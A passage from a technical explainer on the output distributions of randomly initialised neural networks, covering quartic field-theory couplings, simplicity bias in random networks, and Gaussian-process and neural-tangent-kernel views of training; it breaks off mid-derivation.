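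To first order in $g_4$, this log-density has the fourth cumulant

$$\kappa_4(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)=-24\,g_4\int\prod_{i=1}^{4}K(x_i,y)\,dy,$$

where $K$ is the kernel without the output bias. The integral fixes how the cumulant varies with the four inputs, and $g_4$ sets only its overall size. One number thus replaces the 715 entries for ten inputs. Physicists call such a term local because it multiplies values of the function at the same point. The coupling of a general quartic term would be a function of four separate inputs.

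Halverson and colleagues measured the fourth moment of ten million random networks, subtracted the Gaussian prediction and divided the remainder by the integral. This gave an estimate of $g_4$ for each choice of four inputs, and they averaged these estimates. They then used the average to predict the sixth moment, which includes products of the kernel and the fourth cumulant, and ignored the sixth cumulant.

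In their plots, the quartic term brings the predicted sixth moment close to the measured one. The exact cumulants at one input show how much of the gap the quartic term should close. The table gives each prediction as a percentage of the exact sixth moment, for the widths used in the experiments. For Gauss-net and the erf network, the input is close to zero.

| Network | Width | Gaussian prediction | With the quartic term |
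|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-net | 1,000 | 94.3% | 98.1% |
| ReLU | 20 | 54% | 94% |
| Erf | 5 | 96.7% | 99.99% |

Halverson and colleagues describe the match for Gauss-net as excellent, although the exact calculation leaves a gap of almost 2%. Sampling may explain part of the difference between their result and the exact one. Half of Gauss-net's sixth cumulant comes from hidden units whose bias is more than six standard deviations above its mean. Only one unit in a billion has a bias that large, so the ten billion units in the experiment would contain about ten. A sample with fewer would underestimate the sixth moment and make the prediction look more accurate.

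This test mainly confirms that the sixth cumulant is small at these widths. It does not depend on the quartic term being local, because at a single input the same prediction can be made from the kernel and the fourth cumulant, without a log-density.

### The cutoff and the renormalisation flow

For ReLU, the integral over $y$ is infinite because the kernel grows in proportion to $|y|$. Halverson and colleagues therefore restrict each coordinate of $y$ to the range from $-\Lambda$ to $\Lambda$, with a cutoff $\Lambda$ much larger than any input in the experiment. They compare this to limiting the brightness of images. If zero means grey and the experiment uses greyish images, the exact limits on very dark and very bright pixels should not affect the results.

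With a single input number, no biases and weights of variance 1 (divided by the width for the outgoing weights), the kernel is $xy/2$ for inputs of the same sign and zero otherwise. For four positive inputs the cumulant formula becomes

$$\kappa_4=-\frac{3}{10}\,g_4\,\Lambda^5\,x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

The exact fourth cumulant is $15x_1x_2x_3x_4/(4N)$, so the coupling must be

$$g_4=-\frac{12.5}{N\Lambda^5}.$$

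At a width of 20 and a cutoff of 100, its size is $6.25\times10^{-11}$. Halverson and colleagues report a best fit of $6.2\times10^{-11}$ for ReLU, though that fit uses the opposite sign convention.

Doubling the cutoff divides the coupling by 32 and leaves the fourth cumulant unchanged. This dependence on the cutoff is the renormalisation flow of the coupling. For $d$ input numbers the integral grows as $\Lambda^{d+4}$, so the coupling has to satisfy

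$$\frac{dg_4}{d\ln\Lambda}=-(d+4)\,g_4.$$

On logarithmic axes, the coupling plotted against the cutoff follows a straight line with slope $-(d+4)$, where $d$ is the number of input numbers. Halverson and colleagues measured the coupling for $d = 1$, $2$ and $3$ and found slopes very close to $-5$, $-6$ and $-7$. In one dimension, they varied the cutoff from 7 to 100,000, over which the coupling shrinks by a factor of about $6\times10^{20}$.

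We learn little about the networks from this agreement, because the measured coupling at every cutoff is the same measured moment divided by a calculated integral. Any nonzero value of the moment would have produced the same slope.

Halverson and colleagues also use the flow to argue that higher-order terms are negligible. For ReLU, the coupling $g_6$ of a sixth-power term falls as $\Lambda^{-(d+6)}$, faster than $g_4$. Both couplings shrink along the flow, which makes them "irrelevant" in the renormalisation sense. Halverson and colleagues keep the $g_4$ term because it is the largest that can account for the non-Gaussianity.

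The integral that multiplies $g_6$ grows as $\Lambda^{d+6}$, so the effect of $g_6$ on the sixth moment does not shrink as the cutoff $\Lambda$ increases. At a width of 20, the ReLU network's sixth cumulant makes up about 6% of its sixth moment, whatever the cutoff. The sixth cumulant is negligible in wide networks because $1/N$ is small.

Gauss-net does not need a cutoff because its kernel quickly falls to zero. Once $\Lambda$ is much larger than $\xi$, increasing it further has almost no effect on the coupling. The scaling argument suggests that $g_4$ should fall slightly faster than $g_6$ near zero. Halverson and colleagues note this and rely on the measurements, in which the quartic term still dominates. The claim that one number is enough therefore rests more on the experiments and the $1/N$ scaling than on the renormalisation group.

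### Predictions at new inputs

Halverson and colleagues also tested whether one coupling could predict the fourth moment at inputs not used in the fit. They fitted $g_4$ at six training inputs, which were the test inputs multiplied by 0.71, and then predicted the deviation from the Gaussian value at the six test inputs. The table compares the mean squared errors with and without the coupling.

| Network | Error without the coupling | Error with one coupling | Mean percentage error with one coupling |
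|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-net | 0.019 | $6.8\times10^{-10}$ | 0.015% |
| ReLU | 0.003 | $7.6\times10^{-12}$ | 0.0035% |
| Erf | 0.006 | $8.3\times10^{-10}$ | 0.030% |

One number reduced the squared error by factors of about 7 million for erf, 28 million for Gauss-net and 400 million for ReLU.

They also tried more flexible log-densities. Letting the coupling vary in proportion to $x^2$ made the squared error about 5 times smaller for ReLU and 40 times smaller for erf, but hardly changed it for Gauss-net. They then added a non-local term, $f(x)^2f(y)^2$ integrated over both inputs. This slightly improved the result for ReLU and made the other two worse than with a single coupling.

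The choice of inputs explains much of this success. As in the earlier measurements, the ReLU inputs were positive and the networks had no biases, so every network satisfied $f(x)=x\,f(1)$. This makes both the true fourth cumulant and the local prediction proportional to $x_1x_2x_3x_4$. One number must therefore fit every combination of inputs, apart from numerical error, so the ReLU experiment could not have provided evidence against the model.

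The Gauss-net inputs were again within 0.01 of zero. With the weights and biases of the experiment, its exact fourth cumulant is

$$\kappa_4=\frac1N\Big(3\,e^{\,4+\frac12(\sum x_i)^2-\sum x_i^2}-K_{12}K_{34}-K_{13}K_{24}-K_{14}K_{23}\Big),$$

where $K_{12}$ is the kernel at $x_1$ and $x_2$ without the output bias. Across the test inputs it varies by less than 0.1%. A model that returned the same value for every combination of inputs would have done about as well as the local log-density. The erf inputs lay between 0.002 and 0.012, where the moment is also nearly constant.

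Because the inputs were so close together, two very different log-densities fit the experiment's data almost equally well. For Gauss-net, the single-coupling fit gives a deviation of 0.138 in the fourth moment. The fit with all three terms gives about 0.133, calculated from the rounded couplings, and 85% of that comes from the non-local term.

The typical prediction error was also much smaller than the sampling noise. It was about 0.00003, whereas ten million networks determine the fourth moment of Gauss-net only to within about 0.012. Two independent samples would hardly ever agree so closely, so the experiment probably used the same networks for the training and test inputs. If so, it tested whether the fit carries over to new inputs, but not whether it carries over to a new sample of networks.

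### What happens further from zero

Halverson and colleagues designed Gauss-net to test a conjecture about when the coupling is constant. They used the physicist Gerard 't Hooft's principle of technical naturalness, which holds that a quantity can be expected to stay small if setting it to zero would restore a symmetry. Because the Gauss-net kernel does not change when all inputs shift by the same amount, they conjectured that the coupling should vary little from one input to another.

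They found a nearly constant coupling for Gauss-net, but also for ReLU and erf, whose kernels change under such a shift. The choice of inputs is therefore a likelier explanation than symmetry.

Gauss-net's fourth cumulant does not share the symmetry of its kernel. The exact formula gives $3(e^{4+4x^2}-1)/N$ at a single input $x$, which is 56 times larger at $x=1$ than at $x=0$. A local log-density with a constant coupling would give the same value at both inputs, so the coupling in the conjecture cannot be constant even though the kernel is symmetric.

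The next table compares exact fourth cumulants with those predicted by a single constant coupling. The coupling is chosen to match the exact cumulant at one reference input, and each value is given relative to that cumulant. The reference input is zero for Gauss-net and Cos-net, and either of the two inputs for ReLU. Cos-net, from *Neural Network Field Theories*, has a cosine activation and a kernel with the same Gaussian shape as Gauss-net's.

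| Network | Inputs | Exact | One coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-net | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 56 | 1 |
| Gauss-net | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Cos-net | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 1.33 | 0.01 |
| ReLU, $d=1$ | 1, 1, −1, −1 | −0.07 | 0 |
| ReLU, $d=2$ | two pairs at right angles | 0.12 | 0.32 |

The inputs 0 and 3 are three kernel lengths apart, so the outputs there are almost uncorrelated. Their squares are still dependent, because each hidden unit affects both outputs. A unit with an unusually large outgoing weight tends to make both larger in magnitude. A local quartic term can connect two inputs only through points $y$ where the kernel with both inputs is appreciable, and there are almost no such points between 0 and 3.

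The ReLU row for opposite signs has a different cause. Without biases, a unit with one scalar input is active for either positive inputs or negative ones, so if more units than usual are active on one side, fewer are active on the other. Large outputs at 1 therefore go with slightly smaller ones at $-1$, which makes the cumulant negative. The local prediction is exactly zero because the kernel vanishes for inputs of opposite sign.

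Halverson and colleagues found that one coupling can describe the distribution well over a narrow range of inputs. However, it does not generally replace the full fourth cumulant.

### Non-local log-densities

*Neural Network Field Theories* drops the assumption that the quartic term is local. It uses the same Edgeworth expansion that produced the Hermite correction to calculate the log-density from the cumulants, whereas physicists normally start with a simple log-density and calculate the cumulants from it.

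For a finite set of inputs, let $\mathbf f$ be the list of outputs and $u=K^{-1}\mathbf f$, where $K$ is the matrix of kernel entries. To order $1/N$, the quartic part of the log-density is

$$S_4=-\frac1{24}\sum_{a,b,c,d}\kappa_4(x_a,x_b,x_c,x_d)\,u_au_bu_cu_d.$$

The ReLU network with one input number provides a small example. Take the inputs 1 and $-1$ and scale the outputs to variance 1. They are uncorrelated, so $u$ is the same as $\mathbf f$, and the quartic part is

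$$S_4=-\frac{0.625}{N}\Big(f(1)^4+f(-1)^4\Big)+\frac{0.25}{N}f(1)^2f(-1)^2.$$

The last term connects two different inputs and accounts for the negative cumulant in the table above. A single local coupling leaves it out.

In general, this approach reintroduces all 715 fourth-order entries in the log-density for ten inputs. For a one-hidden-layer network, we can calculate each entry from the activation, the weight distribution and the width, so none of them has to be fitted to data.

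To order $1/N$, the paper's log-density for Cos-net has a local quadratic part and a non-local quartic part. Gauss-net can have the same kernel as Cos-net but has a different fourth cumulant, so the Gaussian limit does not determine the first correction.

Stopping at the quartic term works because each higher cumulant is smaller by another factor of $1/N$. The cumulants don't shrink this way when the non-Gaussianity comes from dependence between hidden units. In the earlier example, $\alpha$ controlled how often all the units shared a random shift. At infinite width and small $\alpha$, the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants are about $9\alpha$, $225\alpha$ and $11{,}025\alpha$ when the weights and the independent parts of the hidden values have variance 1. They all shrink in proportion to $\alpha$, so reducing $\alpha$ doesn't make any order negligible compared with the one before. Infinitely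 many cumulants then contribute to every coupling, and in general no finite number of terms gives a systematic approximation.

Non-perturbative methods, which do not expand in powers of a small coupling, could be useful in such cases. *Neural Network Field Theories* cites earlier work that applied non-perturbative renormalisation to neural networks.

The paper also shows how to build a network whose log-density has one local quartic term. It takes an infinitely wide network that is a Gaussian process and multiplies the probability of each set of weights by $\exp(-g_4\int f(y)^4\,dy)$, where $f$ is the function those weights produce. This makes the weights depend on one another, so the central limit theorem no longer guarantees Gaussian outputs. The resulting network has infinitely many parameters, but its log-density is quartic, and its designer can choose the coupling $g_4$.

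## Whether a simpler distribution means simpler functions

A Gaussian process produces smooth functions if its kernel falls slowly as two inputs move apart, and noise if the kernel drops to zero immediately.

A linear network with $d$ inputs computes $f(x)=s\cdot x$, where $s=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i a_iw_i$ is a list of $d$ slopes. If the incoming weights $w_i$ are Gaussian, then for any fixed outgoing weights $a_i$ the slopes are independent Gaussians with equal variance. The direction of $s$ is therefore uniformly random at any width $N$, and only the distribution of its length changes with $N$. If the network answers "yes" when $f(x)>0$ and "no" otherwise, the length of $s$ has no effect on the answers. Every yes-or-no function then has exactly the same probability with one hidden unit as with a million, even though the excess kurtosis of the output falls from 6 to 0.000006 over that range.

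Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, proved a related result for linear networks of any depth. They feed the network every string of $n$ zeros and ones and count the "yes" answers. The distribution of this count does not depend on the number of layers or their widths. If flipping the sign of any weight leaves the weight distribution unchanged, the count is also uniformly distributed, so each value from 0 to $2^n-1$ has probability $2^{-n}$.

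The case $n=2$ shows why. Suppose the first slope is larger in absolute value than the second. If both slopes are positive, the network outputs "yes" for 01, 10 and 11. If only the first is positive, it outputs "yes" for 10 and 11. If only the second is positive, it outputs "yes" only for 01. If both are negative, it never outputs "yes". These four sign patterns are equally likely, so the number of inputs that get a "yes" is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

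With seven bits, the function that always answers "no" therefore has probability 1/128. There are $2^{128}$ yes-or-no functions of seven bits, so if all of them were equally likely, each would have probability $2^{-128}$. This network strongly favours a very simple function, and its width is not the cause.

### Gaussian networks whose draws resemble noise

In the opposite case, a random network's outputs at different inputs are nearly independent. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) gives conditions under which this happens. Dunbar and Aaronson wanted a neural-network version of a conjecture about whether rare behaviour in random circuits always has a short explanation.

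Their networks have Gaussian weights, no biases and inputs of equal length. The weight variance keeps the output variance at 1 in every layer. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the values at two inputs. At infinite width, each hidden layer replaces $\rho$ with

$$C(\rho)=c_0+c_1\rho+c_2\rho^2+\cdots,\qquad c_0=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The coefficients come from expanding the activation in Hermite polynomials. They are never negative, and they add up to 1 because identical inputs must give identical outputs.

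If the activation has mean zero, then $c_0=0$. If it is also nonlinear, some of the total weight lies on $\rho^2$ or higher powers, which are smaller than $\rho$ in magnitude. Each layer then shrinks the correlation towards zero, eventually multiplying it by about $c_1$. If the mean is nonzero, all inputs share a component in every layer, and the correlation settles at a positive value instead, which is 1 for ReLU.

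ReLU has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. Subtracting this constant gives a shifted ReLU that meets the condition, with $c_1=0.73$. The table shows results for two inputs 60 degrees apart, passed through networks with each activation.

| Hidden layers | Correlation, ReLU | Correlation, shifted ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

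If the outputs for the two inputs are jointly Gaussian with correlation $\rho$, their signs differ with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. After ten layers, the two inputs receive different answers in 15% of ReLU networks and 49% of shifted-ReLU networks, compared with 50% by chance. The two architectures have the same number of parameters.

The theorem covers any fixed set of inputs in which none is a multiple of another. The covariances shrink exponentially with depth if and only if the activation is nonlinear with mean zero. Width only makes the outputs Gaussian, and for most activations it has to grow exponentially with depth to keep the finite-width corrections small enough. Under these conditions, the total variation distance between the outputs and independent standard Gaussians also falls exponentially with depth. The proof uses Roberts and Yaida's expansion in powers of $1/N$ and assumes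 that its higher-order terms stay small.

In this limit the log-density at $m$ inputs is

$$S=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}f(x_i)^2.$$

It is hard to imagine a simpler distribution than this one, in which every variance is 1 and every covariance is zero. But the yes-or-no answers behave like the fair coin tosses described earlier. All $2^m$ patterns are equally likely, and the answer at one input gives no information about the answer at another.

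At any finite depth the functions are still continuous, so very close inputs get similar values. But each shifted-ReLU layer multiplies the gap $1-\rho$ between two nearly identical inputs by about 1.47, so the distance over which the function looks smooth shrinks with depth. With plain ReLU the factor is 1.

### The kernel's spectrum

Correlations describe only two inputs at a time, so to see what a kernel implies for whole functions, we split each draw into simple and complicated parts. We write the bits of an input as $+1$ and $-1$. Every function of seven bits is then a constant plus a weighted sum of products of bits, such as $x_1$, $x_2x_5$ or $x_1x_3x_4$. Flipping a bit changes the sign of a product only if the product contains that bit, so products of few bits are the simple parts. The product of all seven, called the parity function, changes sign whichever bit is flipped.

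For fully connected networks with equal-length inputs, the kernel depends only on how many bits two inputs share. Whenever a kernel has this property, the weights of different products are uncorrelated, and their variances are proportional to the kernel's eigenvalues (its spectrum). Each eigenvalue depends only on the number of bits in the product, so a kernel favours simple functions, in this sense, if its eigenvalues fall quickly as that number rises.

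The table gives the share of the average squared output that comes from each kind of term, for infinitely wide networks without biases.

| Network | Constant | Single bits | Pairs | Three or more bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 1 hidden layer | 34.2% | 50.0% | 14.8% | 1.0% |
| Shifted ReLU, 1 hidden layer | 3.5% | 73.3% | 21.7% | 1.5% |
| ReLU, 10 hidden layers | 87.6% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 4.5% |
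| Shifted ReLU, 10 hidden layers | 1.7% | 11.8% | 21.0% | 65.5% |
| Independent outputs | 0.8% | 5.5% | 16.4% | 77.3% |

All five rows describe Gaussian processes. With one hidden layer, the shift mostly removes the constant. After ten layers, the typical function is close to a constant with ReLU and close to noise with shifted ReLU. However, the share of terms with three or more bits rises from 1.0% to 4.5% for the deep ReLU network, so it is not simpler by every measure.

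Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, used this approach to test whether neural networks in general are biased towards simple functions, since earlier experiments had covered only ReLU networks. They calculated spectra for bit strings, points on a sphere and Gaussian inputs, and found that the three behave very similarly in high dimensions. ReLU networks showed the bias, but with S-shaped activations it depended on depth and the size of the weights, and was absent in some settings. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues attributed its absence to large weights deep in the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

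The spectrum also matters for training in the infinite-width limit where the neural tangent kernel stays fixed. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) summarises work showing that the kernel's eigenvalues determine the inductive bias, which for common architectures is strongly towards simple functions.

### The distance to a different answer

For ReLU networks, this preference can be proved without computing a spectrum. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2019) measures simplicity by how many input bits must be flipped to change the network's classification. For a function chosen uniformly at random, flipping one well-chosen bit is almost always enough, and flipping bits in random order takes two flips on average.

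Their heuristic argument starts with a single bit flip in a string of $n$ bits, which lowers the correlation between the original and flipped inputs from 1 to $1-2/n$. Let $r$ be the slope of the output correlation, as a function of the input correlation, at identical inputs. The output correlation then falls to about $1-2r/n$, and the change in the output has variance $4rK/n$, where $K$ is the output variance. If successive changes are roughly independent, $h$ random flips produce a change of variance $4rhK/n$, which reaches $K$ after about $n/(4r)$ flips. For ReLU, $r$ is at most 1, so the answer should stay the same for about $n/4$ random flips or more.

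Someone who picks the most damaging bits needs far fewer. The largest of $n$ independent Gaussian changes is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations, which suggests that the nearest string with a different answer is about $\sqrt{n/(8r\ln n)}$ flips away. The theorem has the same form with a slightly larger constant. For infinitely wide networks and long strings, the average distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi r\ln n}}.$$

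With $r=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, this is 4.8 flips. De Palma and colleagues also proved that the average number of random flips needed grows in proportion to $n$.

They checked both results on random ReLU networks with two hidden layers, averaging over 1,000 trials for each string length $n$. The distance to the nearest string with a different answer matched the formula once $n$ reached about 100. The measured constant was 0.405, close to the predicted $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 0.399. When bits were flipped at random, the answer changed after about $n/3$ flips. Each hidden layer also had $n$ units, so width and string length increased together and the experiment could not isolate the effect of width.

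The formula holds for other activations, but $r$ can be much larger. De Palma and colleagues point out that for tanh it can grow exponentially with depth. For ten layers of shifted ReLU, $r=1.47^{10}$, or about 46, and the predicted distance for 1,000 bits falls from 4.8 flips to 0.7. A distance below one flip is impossible, so the long-string formula no longer applies at this length, but the result suggests that flipping a single bit would change many answers. Dunbar and Aaronson's noise-like networks are therefore compatible with this theorem.

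### Sampling functions of seven bits

We can also find out which functions a network favours by drawing its parameters at random many times and counting how often each function appears. Guillermo Valle Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis of the University of Oxford did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, a yes-or-no output and 2,001 parameters. They checked that it can represent almost all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions.

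They wrote each function as the string of its 128 answers and measured complexity with a version of the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm. The algorithm splits a string into words that have not appeared earlier in it, so a repetitive string produces few words. The complexity $\tilde K(f)$ is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards and multiplied by $\log_2128=7$. The two constant strings get the value 7.

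The largest sample contained $10^{10}$ networks. Samples of $10^7$ for other weight distributions gave nearly the same probabilities, and the comparison with complexity used $10^8$. Every frequent function had low complexity. The probability of the $k$-th most frequent function was close to $1/(88.7k)$, where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of $2^{128}$. This would give the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. It would also make the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of $10^{10}$ can show only about ten of them directly, so the rest is extrapolation.

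The data also respected an upper bound from algorithmic information theory,

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. The idea behind the bound is that a probable function has a short description. Suppose a short program can draw the network's weights and evaluate it. The program can then, in principle, work out the probability of every function and assign shorter codewords to more probable ones, so that $f$ gets about $-\log_2P(f)$ bits. The length of the shortest program that produces $f$, called its Kolmogorov complexity, is therefore at most this number plus a constant. Rearranging gives the bound with $a=1$. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so in practice $\tilde K$ replaces it, and nobody has proved the bound in that form.

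Typical draws also depend on the number of functions at each level of complexity $K$, which grows roughly as $2^K$. If $P(f)$ falls as $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If $P(f)$ falls only as $2^{-0.9K}$, the total probability at each level grows as $2^{0.1K}$, so a level 100 bits higher is about a thousand times more likely.

The ten-layer networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* show both outcomes. They had 40 tanh units per layer, and each weight distribution was sampled $10^8$ times. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1 (before the usual scaling with width), the probability was spread almost evenly over levels of complexity. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average function. But the average function's probability is only $3\times10^{-39}$,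 so each of the simplest functions had a probability of roughly $3\times10^{-14}$, and nearly all draws gave complex functions.

For ReLU, the same change in the weights made hardly any difference. Without biases, it makes none, because it rescales the output without changing its sign. With tanh, large weights make each unit act almost like a step function, so nearby inputs separate more quickly.

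The effect also appears with images. The preprint of the same study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), used ten-layer tanh networks to classify 1,000 images of handwritten digits. It measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between different answers are packed around the data. Across 20,000 draws, doubling the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 2 made complex functions much more probable.

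In samples of a million ReLU networks with 40 units per layer, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that going from no hidden layers to two produced more complex functions, probably because the network could represent more of them. Beyond two layers, the distribution moved back towards simple functions. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved a version of this second effect for infinitely wide networks without biases. They showed that adding a ReLU layer never makes the "yes" and "no" answers more balanced on average, as measured by their entropy. As more layers are added, the network eventually gives every input the same answer, as the rising correlations in the first table suggest.

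Extra ReLU layers can thus make typical functions simpler while making their distribution more complicated, since the excess kurtosis grows as about $15L/N$.

### Probable functions and simple functions

The upper bound on $P(f)$ implies that every function with large probability is simple. The converse, that every simple function has large probability, does not follow and is false, though people sometimes read the bound that way.

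Parity is a counterexample. A very short program computes it, but a single flip always changes its answer. De Palma and colleagues conclude from their theorem that its probability is exponentially small in the number of bits. For a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without biases, and an odd number of bits written as $\pm1$, it is exactly zero. ReLU satisfies $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$, so

$$f(x)-f(-x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i a_i\,w_i\cdot x,$$

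which is linear in $x$. Flipping an odd number of bits reverses parity, so a network that computed parity would give $x$ and $-x$ opposite answers. The sign of this linear function would then equal the parity of every input, which is impossible for three or more bits. No number of hidden units changes this.

The bound also holds for a network with no preference among functions. If all $2^{128}$ functions have probability $2^{-128}$, then $P(f)\le2^{-K(f)}$ for every function with $K(f)\le128$, and a small constant in the bound covers the rest. The simple functions lie far below the bound. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues make the same point about the general argument: it shows that any bias a network has is towards simple functions, but not that the network is biased. Evidence for the bias has to come from sampling, the spectrum or theorems about particular architectures.

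### Activations and other components

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared a wider range of architectures. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a 64-by-64 grid of two-dimensional inputs and treated the outputs as a greyscale picture. Their main measure of complexity was the average frequency in the picture's Fourier transform, weighted by the size of each component. They also used the average order in a Chebyshev polynomial expansion and Lempel–Ziv compression, and the three measures agreed closely.

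ReLU networks had low complexity at every depth and weight size tested, with almost no variation between draws. GELU, Swish and SELU, which are smoother relatives of ReLU, behaved similarly, but their complexity increased slightly with larger weights or more layers. Complexity rose sharply with tanh, Gaussian and sine activations. Residual connections reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels for every activation, and layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to a standard size, made complexity independent of weight size. Multiplying hidden values together, as gating and attention layers do, raised complexity even with ReLU.

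Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preferred frequency. It has one layer of sine units, one for each frequency, with fixed incoming weights, so a function drawn at random from it looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train the network, but they found it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity.

Some of this carries over to transformers. In one experiment, untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generated 100-token sequences, and the Lempel–Ziv complexity was averaged over 1,000 sequences. The standard architecture produced fairly simple sequences. Replacing its GELU activation with ReLU made them simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex.

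*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) concludes from the sampling studies and related proofs that architecture and initialisation are sources of inductive bias. Both affect the function distribution mainly through the kernel.

### What width itself contributes

For one hidden layer, part of the answer is exact. The kernel is the same at every width, so any average that involves only products of two outputs is the same too. The mean squared difference between the outputs at two inputs, for example, is

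$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-f(x'))^2\big]=K(x,x)+K(x',x')-2K(x,x').$$

The average squared size of each Fourier component is also independent of width, as are the one-layer rows of the spectrum table. By these measures of smoothness, functions drawn from a network with three hidden units are, on average, exactly as simple as those drawn from one with three million.

Measures based on yes-or-no answers can depend on width, but only slightly once the network is wide. For a ReLU network with Gaussian weights and two inputs at right angles, the answers differ with probability 39.7% at infinite width. Expanding in powers of $1/N$ gives a correction of about $-0.11/N$, so the probability is 39.6% at a width of 100. The excess kurtosis at that width is 0.15, so the departure from a Gaussian is easy to measure but has almost no effect on this kind of complexity. The narrower network is also slightly less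 sensitive to the change of input, which is the opposite of what we would expect if width brought simplicity.

In deeper networks the kernel can shift by an amount of order $1/N$, so the exact result no longer holds. Teney and colleagues nevertheless found that width had no impact on complexity in their experiments. They explain that the contributions of the units in a layer average out to something that does not depend on the number of units. Valle Pérez and colleagues had similarly predicted in 2018 that extra parameters should hardly change $P(f)$ once a network can represent essentially every function, although they did not test a range of widths.

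Very narrow networks are different because they can represent few functions. A network with a single ReLU unit and no biases outputs "no" for every input when its outgoing weight is negative, which happens half the time. Otherwise it separates the inputs with a single flat boundary. Adding units makes more complicated functions possible, so widening a very narrow network makes a typical randomly drawn function more complex.

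Widening a network can also increase its complexity by one measure and leave it unchanged by another. In a network with one input and biases, each ReLU unit puts one kink in the graph of the function, so a function drawn from a network of width $N$ has $N$ kinks and $N+1$ straight pieces. A network with a thousand units therefore has about 90 times as many pieces as one with ten. But the change of slope at each kink shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, and the mean squared slope of the function is the same at both widths.

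## What a Gaussian prior implies for learning

An untrained random network makes no useful predictions, so the function distribution affects generalisation only through training. Bayesian training is the simplest kind to analyse. It keeps the random functions that agree with the training examples and discards the rest. For a Gaussian process, the distribution of the remaining functions, called the posterior, has a closed form.

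### Conditioning on the training examples

Suppose there are $m$ training inputs with labels $y_1,\dots,y_m$, collected in a vector $y$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and let $k(x)$ be the list of kernel values between a new input $x$ and each training input. Given that the function passes through all the labels, its value at $x$ is Gaussian with

$$\mu(x)=k(x)^{T}K^{-1}y,\qquad v(x)=K(x,x)-k(x)^{T}K^{-1}k(x).$$

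Statisticians call this Gaussian process regression. The mean is the prediction, and the variance measures how much the remaining functions disagree about it.

As an example, take the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel from earlier, scaled so that the output has variance 1 for inputs of length 1. Two training inputs point in the directions 0° and 90° and have labels 1 and $-1$. The new input points at 30°. The kernel is 0.318 between the training inputs, 0.881 between the new input and the first, and 0.609 between the new input and the second. Then

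$$k(x)^{T}K^{-1}=(0.881,\;0.609)\begin{pmatrix}1&0.318\\0.318&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=(0.764,\;0.366).$$

The prediction is $0.764-0.366$, or about 0.40. The variance is $1-0.764\times0.881-0.366\times0.609$, or about 0.10, compared with 1 before training. If both labels were 1, the prediction would be 1.13, but the variance would be the same because it does not depend on the labels.

When the labels contain noise, the noise variance is added to the diagonal of $K$. With a noise variance of 0.25, the prediction falls to 0.29 and the mean function no longer passes through the training labels. At the first training input it is 0.73 instead of 1.

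### No parameter count in the predictor

The formulas contain the kernel, the training inputs and the labels, but neither the width $N$ nor the number of parameters $p$. The mean function in the example is

$$\mu(x)=1.467\,\big[K(x,x_1)-K(x,x_2)\big],$$

which has one coefficient for each training example. A network with a million hidden units and one with a billion therefore give almost exactly the same prediction. Once a network is wide enough for the Gaussian approximation to hold, adding units cannot make it overfit.

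A Gaussian process can still overfit for other reasons. Without a noise term, it reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. How much this harms its predictions on other inputs depends on the kernel and the data.

The formulas are exact only at infinite width. As a real network's layers widen, its Bayesian posterior converges to that of the Gaussian process, and *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* bounds the distance between the two for a fixed set of training examples. In *Lecture notes* (2026), Helias, Lindner and colleagues similarly obtain the Gaussian process as the limit of the Bayesian posterior when the width is large and the number of examples is limited.

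Researchers also use the kernel in place of the network to save computation. Wiederhold and colleagues cite its use in ranking architectures without training them and in compressing a large dataset into a few synthetic examples.

### Gradient descent on a wide network

People usually train a network by drawing its parameters at random and then repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error on the training set, rather than by conditioning. In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that training by repeated adjustment also becomes simple at infinite width.

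Let the loss be half the sum of squared errors, and let gradient descent run in very small steps with learning rate $\eta$. By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$ changes as

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_j},$$

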